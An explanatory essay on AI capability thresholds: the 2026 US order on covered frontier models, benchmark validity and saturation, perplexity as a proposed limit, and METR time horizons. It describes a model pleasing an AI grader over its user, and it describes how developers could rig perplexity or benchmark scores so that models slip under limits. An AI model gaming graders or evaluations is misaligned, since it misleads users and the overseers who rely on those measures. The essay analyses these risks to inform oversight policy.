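President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

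The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold, classifying individual models, or both. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish the tests, the threshold value or the names of covered models. It also doesn't specify how many tests to use. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rule depends on one score or several.

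The formal consequences are mild, and every step is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

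The definition of a covered model was due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 5 August, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. By then, about 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government had published no criteria for selecting them. De Mooy also doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice, because companies probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying.

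The government has shown that it can act without any score. In June 2026 an export control order forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 19 days, though no published metric triggered the suspension. Even a bad threshold would have given customers something to watch. Instead, according to De Mooy, they learned without warning that officials could switch off a critical supplier, with no public criteria and no defined route to reinstatement.

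### Whether the score stands for the ability

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to. A written driving exam has good validity for knowledge of the road rules but very little for parking. Tests can go wrong by leaving out part of the ability, as a written exam of driving ability leaves out parking, or by rewarding something else, such as memory of past exams.

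The benchmarks that xAI listed in 2025 illustrate the range. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. BioLP-bench requires the model to find a mistake planted in a laboratory procedure and explain it in its own words. This is closer to the help a struggling experimenter needs, but a procedure in a real laboratory may contain several mistakes or none. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges of the kind that professionals solve in competitions. Every challenge can be solved, but it may be impossible to break into a real network.

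To judge whether a test is valid, people first have to know what ability it is meant to measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon and so meaningfully increase the harm the amateur can do. Somebody has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count. Two companies that decide differently could agree on a model's score on the same test and still disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold.

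The best evidence of validity comes from comparing scores with what happens when people use the model for real work. AI policy has very little such evidence, but there is some in biology.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, supplied by dozens of expert virologists, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many of the questions include images. Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues reported in 2025 that virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. xAI listed this test in its frameworks too, but never set a threshold on it.

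*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues, tested whether such models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use leading AI models of the time, and the other had the internet but not the models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

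Those figures are weak evidence that AI was no help, because they amount to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. One person's result could erase the difference. When almost everyone in both groups fails, a trial of this size can reliably detect only a very large effect. By a conventional calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate to more than 20%, roughly three times the rate in the other group, for the trial to reliably detect the effect.

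On individual tasks, however, the group with AI did better on four of the five, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

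The Virology Capabilities Test and the trial can both be accurate because they measure different things. The test gives the model well-formed questions written by experts. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise the useful part of the answer and carry it out by hand, and the test measures none of these steps. It might be a better guide to how much a model helps people who already have laboratory training, but the trial did not include any such people.

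The trial does not prove that the test is useless or that models are safe in this respect. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by early October 2026. Participants had limited time, and nobody knows how they would have done with a year. They also worked alone on a set course of tasks, while a group planning an attack could divide the work and recruit a specialist.

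A high score on the virology test is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it isn't enough to show that novices can now do dangerous work. A rule that withheld every model scoring above the experts' average would rely on that inference, which the trial failed to support. A company could still withhold such a model because the possible harm is so large, but it should present this as a decision about how much uncertainty to accept.

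The main argument for keeping the written test anyway is speed. A company can run it on every new version of a model, whereas a laboratory trial takes months, and by the time it ends developers have replaced the models it tested. The trial is more useful as an occasional check on what the test score means than as a threshold.

### How a test wears out

Even a valid test may be useful for only a short time. The institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

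The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 with 43 problems in the tier instead of 50. This makes little difference to the conclusion. If no model had solved any of the seven missing problems, removing them would have raised the early score only from about 5% to 6%. Correcting wrong answers might have raised it further, but hardly to anywhere near 97.6%.

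FrontierMath's history should worry anyone who plans to write a test score into law, even though the test does not measure safety. If a regulator had reviewed it once a year, models would have solved almost none of the problems at the first review, and the test would have been nearly saturated soon after the second.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination). OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions.

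OpenAI had picked the problems where faults were most likely to turn up, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%. A 90% threshold might miss an AI model as capable as that programmer and catch a weaker model that had memorised the expected answers.

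Contamination tends to cause false alarms by raising scores, while faulty checks tend to cause missed detections by lowering them. These errors won't reliably cancel out, because their balance changes with each model, depending on its training data.

Changing to a newer test helps only temporarily. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. A rule that names a test should also name the version, who maintains it, and the score at which a successor should replace it. Scores also vary with the harness and with chance, even when the questions are perfect.

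### Secret or public questions

Keeping the questions secret is the usual defence against contamination. It also makes deliberate gaming harder, though the incentive to game depends on the kind of test. A developer wants its model to do well on a test of refusals or honesty, and may train it on the questions until it passes, but benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capability.

WMDP, a public test, shows how the second kind of gaming could work. The paper that introduced it also presents a method for "unlearning", further training that removes hazardous knowledge from a model. Used well, unlearning makes the model safer, but a developer could also use the public questions to make a model fail WMDP while it kept related knowledge that the test doesn't cover. The score would fall in both cases, and an evaluator could tell them apart only by using questions the developer had never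 seen.

Keeping a test's problems secret makes errors in them harder to find. Most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, and Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. If more people had been able to read the problems, they would probably have found some of those errors sooner. But publication doesn't guarantee a quick correction. SWE-bench Verified was public for about a year and a half before OpenAI announced the results of its audit.

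Keeping test questions secret is a bigger problem when the results are secret too. Nobody outside xAI and its partners could judge whether its restricted questions were hard or easy. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that the company did not disclose whether its model had met the 1-in-20 criterion, and the public had no other way to find out.

De Mooy proposes publishing the trigger for review while keeping the tests classified. She points out that US export controls have long worked this way. The government published limits on encryption key length and computer hardware performance, so companies could determine their obligations while officials kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, she wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger review, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether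 its model will face review.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer can read a key's length off the design, but a developer can't know how its model will score on a test the developer has never seen. Publishing a threshold of "70%" would help little if the questions remained classified. De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, to tell developers when to expect the secret test. If the screen used compute, officials would also need a power like the European Commission's to call in models below the compute threshold.

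If a developer can submit several versions of a model and learn which ones are covered, it can also work out roughly where a secret threshold is, and perhaps which skills count towards it. The agency can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and changing some questions each time. But it then has to show that the old and new questions are equally difficult, or equally capable models may be treated differently.

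Without exposing the questions, an agency could publish how many there are, how human experts scored and what share independent reviewers found faulty. It could also let reviewers with security clearance inspect the current test, and release old questions once it has replaced them. Outsiders could then check the quality of past versions, although developers would learn what style of question to expect.

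## Choosing the measure: perplexity as a shared limit

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has stayed useful much longer than most benchmarks. In a post for OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on AI development "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

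Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea straight away. In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said it was the most promising basis for shared standards when used alongside other evaluations. The company wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

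Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS pointed out, and neither OpenAI text specifies which other evaluations would count or how to combine them with perplexity. Without these details, the proposal can't yet be judged as a rule, though there is enough evidence to judge perplexity as a metric.

### What the number measures

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which they then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. At each point in a text, the base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its log-perplexity, or cross-entropy, is

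L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(i)

where n is the number of tokens in the test text and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. Perplexity itself is e^L.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so log-perplexity is 1.03 and perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

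OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki doesn't state which logarithm he uses, so the conversions here assume the natural logarithm, the usual choice in machine learning.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
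| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model: groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | Expected next: further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

A developer would cross a perplexity limit by going below it. Differences in log perplexity look small because they are averaged over every token, including many that any model would predict easily. As the natural log of perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

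### Why Pachocki trusts it

Pachocki starts from the idea that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and later training mainly brings them out. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to capture something of how proofs and programs work. Its average prediction error should therefore give some indication of its general ability, even on tasks that nobody has thought to test.

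He also expects perplexity to stay useful longer than ordinary tests, since models had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time by GPT-4. But OpenAI's graph begins with GPT-3.5. Pachocki explains that, because of their training data, how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

The urgency comes from OpenAI's experience in mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, that model began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could speed up just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep pace. His colleague Boaz Barak described the resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the number, producing better models that in turn come up with more clever ideas. A shared limit would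 interrupt this loop before models become too capable for their developers to monitor.

One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that it responds when a developer gets more capability from the same compute. For example, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff in October that the company's new base model had needed only a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for a comparable model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人* (2026), which was relaying a Business Insider report. In November he gave the model's log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text as 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both statements are right, a compute threshold could apply to only one of two models with similar perplexity.

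Perplexity is also available earlier than most test scores. Developers can measure it throughout a training run and often forecast it, so they could stop training before the model reaches an agreed limit. They can't test what a model can do as an agent until they have trained it to act as one.

### Whether a lower number causes new abilities

Pachocki's evidence is a series of models from one company, OpenAI. Over the same years, OpenAI changed much else, including how it trained models after pretraining and how long they could reason before answering. Almost any quantity that improved steadily after 2022 would correlate with the same new abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, believes Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts it shows that lower perplexity caused them. He asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time.

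Even if lower perplexity does produce new abilities, nobody has shown that they can predict which ability will appear at which value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's graph each capability would appear. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear beforehand. He expects new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive result from a model in that range would seem to confirm his expectation.

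Researchers had a similar argument about GPT-3. The LessWrong post *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* quotes an older comment that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text. The comment is right that people could not have predicted from that score what GPT-3 would be able to do. It goes too far if it means that prediction error is irrelevant, because GPT-3 came from an effort to reduce it.

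Reaching a limit of 0.70 would mean that models have gone further than before, and that past steps of this kind brought surprises. That can be a good reason to stop and test, but it gives no particular reason to choose 0.70 over 0.72. A capability threshold is meant to correspond to a described level of danger, and this limit would not.

### Progress after pretraining

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing their perplexity. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts each token of an existing text. The steps a reasoning model writes before answering aren't part of that text, so improving them doesn't change the score.

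OpenAI's own graph shows how much progress perplexity can miss. Mowshowitz reads it as placing GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although they are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 28 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished. Mowshowitz sees rapid improvement in pretraining only from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large drop in perplexity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

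He also notes that GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. This implies that a limit set between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was more capable on most tasks. A perplexity limit can therefore put models in the wrong order, even when one company measures all of them on the same text.

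In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested how much progress would continue under a cap. He studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used a linear regression to predict each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. If perplexity alone determined the scores, release date would make no difference.

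At a fixed perplexity, models released later scored substantially higher, by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so progress without better pretraining was about 52% as fast as progress overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%).

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Over two years, the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov doesn't see this as a reason to reject the cap, since halving the rate might be the right amount of slowing. The estimate also partly supports Pachocki, because nearly half of the improvement disappears when perplexity is held fixed.

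Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over. One reason to expect a weaker effect is that companies that can't improve pretraining would move people and chips to later training, where progress might then speed up. OpenAI's history also suggests this, with a gain of 28 points in almost three years while perplexity changed little. That is about 10 points a year, faster than Ivanov's estimate, but the period includes the introduction of reasoning models, which may have caused a one-off jump.

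A model can also have very low perplexity and still disappoint its users. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but poor at working out what users wanted, and inclined to satisfy an AI grader even when the user wanted something else. Pachocki's metric was never meant to measure usefulness. But a model that solves very hard problems while misreading its instructions may be more dangerous than an equally intelligent one that follows them, and perplexity would not distinguish between them.

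### The same model with another tokenizer

Log-perplexity is a model's average loss per token, and companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make over the same text, but each prediction is harder, so log-perplexity goes up.

Dividing by the amount of text fixes this. If a token contains b bytes on average (in plain English text or code, a byte is one character), then

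bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 and tokens that average 4 bytes needs 0.76 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.274 bits per byte. If another company's model also needs 0.274 bits per byte for the same text, but its tokens average 3.5 bytes, its log-perplexity is 0.274 × 3.5 × 0.693 = 0.665. The two models predict the text equally well, but the second would already be past Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70, while the first would still be well short of it.

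A model of the same quality with 5-byte tokens would have a log-perplexity of 0.95, which is worse than GPT-4's. A limit in raw log-perplexity would therefore reward companies for choosing longer tokens. A developer might accept some loss of efficiency for another year of unrestricted training.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, rejects the proposal partly because tokenizers differ, but this is the proposal's easiest fault to fix. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte when companies use different tokenizers. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, had already developed a way to adjust for tokenizer differences, and Ivanov also adjusted for them. Whoever drafts a limit should state it in bits per byte from the start.

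The problem may affect OpenAI's own graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI changed to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on the concern that the graph may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer put 5% more code into each token, GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.96 when measured with the new tokenizer, and the change could explain some of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same graph in bits per byte.

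### OpenAI's code as the test text

Pachocki chose OpenAI's internal code because the company relies most on results from that code when it judges its own pretraining. This makes the published series more credible in one respect, since OpenAI has a strong interest in measuring its progress accurately. But internal code is a less obvious choice for a measure of general intelligence that other companies are supposed to share.

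The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the choice distorts the graph. Developers have trained recent models to emphasize code more, so those models would predict code better even if their general ability had hardly changed. The steep improvement in 2026 would then come partly from a change in what OpenAI trained on. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

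Ivanov's data give a partial answer. He measured perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The models ranked in much the same order on all three collections, and his main result hardly changed whichever he used. This suggests that code is not a wildly misleading choice. Still, he studied other companies' models, and individual datasets did not always agree so closely. OpenAI could answer Ord directly by publishing values for the same models on ordinary prose. If those fell much less in 2026 than the values for code, Ord would be right.

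*A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (2023) recommends measuring perplexity across many kinds of text instead of extrapolating from one mix. This would also help with a shared limit, because a model trained heavily on biology might stay above a perplexity limit measured on code while becoming much better at predicting laboratory protocols.

Access to the test is a separate difficulty. Microsoft could give a directly comparable figure because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test text and uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Suleyman called that access a special case. Other rivals have little reason to give OpenAI their unreleased models to measure, and OpenAI has little reason to send them its code. An independent body could hold a private set of texts, replace part of it regularly and run the test on each company's premises.

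### The unknown floor

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero on real text, because some of it is arbitrary. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file determines which. Cross-entropy is the sum of this unavoidable uncertainty and the model's own error:

L = floor + model's error

Pachocki says nobody knows how high the floor is. If it is 0.30, a model at 0.76 has an error of 0.46, and moving to 0.70 removes 13% of that error. If the floor is 0.60, the error is 0.16, and the same move removes 38%. The second reduction would be a far larger achievement, and perhaps a far larger jump in ability, although the published number would change by the same amount.

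As models approach the perplexity floor, Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Limits at equal intervals would then allow ever larger leaps between reviews, so developers would need to move the limits closer together over time, without knowing by how much. Noise also becomes a bigger problem, because differences in the third decimal place might start to matter while the test text stays the same size.

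### A good average with wrong answers

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) examined another weakness of averages in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. The five researchers work at Google DeepMind and published the paper almost ten months before Pachocki's post. They studied a simple task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones.

Researchers have proved that, for a wide class of language models, if a model copies some very long string correctly and with near certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity stays close to zero. They tested this on a small model trained for the task and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using strings of only 0s and strings of 0s ending in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, both models became very unlikely to copy the final 1, yet the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer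 together.

Suppose a model copying 1,000 symbols predicts the first 999 with certainty but gives the correct last symbol a probability of 0.7%, for a loss of about 5. The average loss is 5 / 1,000 = 0.005, which looks nearly perfect, but the copy is wrong. One wrong character in a long program can likewise stop it from working.

Veličković and colleagues also show how confidence can outweigh accuracy. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with constant confidence c and is right a share a of the time, its log-perplexity is

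−a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident scores 0.47, while one that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident scores 0.42. The less accurate model gets the lower, better score because its confidence matches its accuracy.

These results are compatible with a broad link between perplexity and ability, because the proof concerns particular strings and the second result concerns models that are close in accuracy. Over a large and varied text, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is very unlikely to come from confidence alone. But the paper is a good reason not to treat a model at 0.699 as meaningfully different from one at 0.701, which is what a strict limit at 0.70 would do.

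### Making the number look worse

Companies have spent years trying to lower perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high. In a footnote, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token that contains a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with that letter, yet it could be arbitrarily capable in other respects.

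A less obvious version would be enough. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a million in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.83. The developer could later remove the handicap with a little more training. An auditor who checked the loss on each token would probably notice such a crude trick, but one who saw only the average would not.

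Developers could also weaken a limit without deception, by moving work to later stages of training or by choosing when pretraining ends. Pachocki notes that progress in training methods can blur the boundary between pretraining and later stages. A rule would have to state when in training a company must measure perplexity, and require a new measurement if the company returns to large-scale text prediction.

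### Where other companies and critics stand

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many schemes to pace AI development. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was less sure it was exactly the right one but thought it much better than compute alone. Suleyman promised that Microsoft would keep sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set. His support carries some weight because he disclosed a result himself, though publishing a result level with a major competitor's is also good publicity.

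O'Shei accepts that companies should have to demonstrate control before they train larger models. He objects to using perplexity as the measure because it can't predict what an agent will do with a key to other software. He wants tests in isolated environments of whether a model completes tasks, respects the limits of its access and behaves safely. OpenAI's proposal allows such tests among its "other measurements", so the disagreement is mostly about which measurement should trigger a halt. Using perplexity lets developers stop early, though they may stop the wrong model. Behavioural tests give a better picture of the danger but can't be run until the model exists.

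Anthropic has taken a different approach. Its chief executive published a second essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, the day of OpenAI's statement. The essay outlines a law that would include rules for pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set them, but gives no values. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency would need a measure to decide which models are "much more capable", so his plan faces the same problem that Pachocki is trying to solve.

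Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for saying it preferred capability tests without naming a concrete metric, and called on it and Google to publish their own perplexity figures. He suspects securities law may explain part of Anthropic's silence. The company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Publishing an important figure that was missing from its prospectus could also expose it to lawsuits. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, suspects METR has already seen equivalent figures in its private review of Anthropic, though he says he has no inside information.

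In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* still described perplexity as a metric OpenAI had suggested. Altman hopes to discuss the metric under the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks companies could start with a smaller step, each publishing its own models' figures over time, even if outsiders can't yet compare companies. Such records would also provide a test of Pachocki's argument. If models from several companies had gained the same abilities at similar values in bits per byte, it would be much harder to attribute the pattern to the passage of time.

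## Setting the line and measuring a model against it

After choosing a metric, whether perplexity, a test score or something else, a company or agency still has to derive a line from the harm it wants to prevent, set an alert line far enough below it to leave time for a response, fix the test conditions, run the test and report how uncertain the result is. A mistake at any of these steps can put a model on the wrong side of the line.

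The time horizon is a good metric to follow through this procedure, because METR has published so much about how it measures horizons and where the measurement fails. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of software tasks. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

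p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### From a harm to a line

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that many cyber thresholds rest on benchmarks alone, with little evidence to connect them to harm. The paper proposes using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a set of linked events, each with a probability that depends on the events leading to it. An analyst can enter a new test result for one event and see how much it changes the probability of harm.

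A very small example shows how a line can come out of such a model. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at an intrusion with three stages, and each success costs $1 million. They complete the first stage 50% of the time and the second 40%. The third stage, writing an exploit, would take a skilled attacker 16 hours, and these criminals manage it only 5% of the time. Expected harm is $2 million a year. If a model completes the third stage with success rate s, expected harm becomes

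200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × s × $1 million = $40 million × s

An agency willing to tolerate $20 million a year would set its limit at s = 50%, which in METR's terms is a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. The $20 million is a value judgement, and the other inputs here are invented. In a real network, each input would have a range that is updated as evidence comes in.

The weakest step is the assumption that 16 hours on a test equal 16 hours of an attacker's work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that its times better reflect the pace of a newcomer to a project than of someone who knows it well. Marcus and Davis call the measure arbitrary in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They argue that GPT-4 could reach 50% success at 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and at 20 minutes on another. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative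 group of people.

These are good objections to treating a horizon as a measure of ability at work in general. They are weaker against a threshold based on the tasks involved in causing a specific harm. In the intrusion example, the agency could time people on writing exploits and ignore every other kind of software task.

Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR hired, but even a tenfold adjustment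 would leave a three- or fourfold difference.

A model's success rate also depends on the kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Across all research tasks of two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

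If models do worse on real work than on the benchmark, a threshold set in benchmark hours triggers too early, which is less dangerous than triggering too late. But an agency can't count on that gap for cyberattacks. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so writing one may be more like a benchmark task than research is.

### How far below to put the alert line

Suppose the agency keeps the 16-hour intervention line and tests the leading models every six months. A model just below the alert line in one round of tests should not be able to pass 16 hours before the next. If horizons double every d months and the rounds are m months apart,

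alert line = intervention line × 2^(−m/d)

If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold between rounds, so the alert line belongs at 5.7 hours. If they double every 89 days, they grow about fourfold, and the line belongs at about 3.9 hours.

Both doubling times come from published estimates. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts to roughly threefold growth a year. METR's estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks released in January 2026, vary with the starting year. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published later estimates.

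| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Alert line |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months | 8.8 hours |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2019 | 196 days | 8.4 hours |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.1 hours |
| METR, January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 3.9 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | METR's 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 5.9 hours |
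| Anthropic, June 2026 | Recent trend | Roughly 4 months | 5.7 hours |

The 89-day figure may be slightly too fast, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its recent measurements. It is still the safer basis for an alert line, where false alarms do little harm.

Even a line at 3.9 hours would have been too high at one recent point. On 19 November 2025, METR published a horizon of 2 h 42 min for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the longest it had measured. A regulator testing that day would have raised no alert and would not have tested again until May 2026. In March, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Some of this jump may be noise, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. But a doubling time describes an average trend, and a single model can land well above it. A rule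 should therefore require every major new model to be tested before the developer puts it to use, with the six-monthly rounds as a minimum.

Forecasters have also tended to guess too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes forecasts for 2026 that looked much too conservative within about two months.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to respond. If securing the model's servers takes three months, the margin has to cover nine months of growth, and the alert line drops from 5.7 to 3.4 hours.

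The margin between the two lines is more reliable than the number of hours at either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour reading could correspond to anything from 7 to 37 hours.

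Equal doublings may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling time that includes the easier range could overstate how fast models will improve beyond it, which is a reason to recalculate the margin regularly from the latest models.

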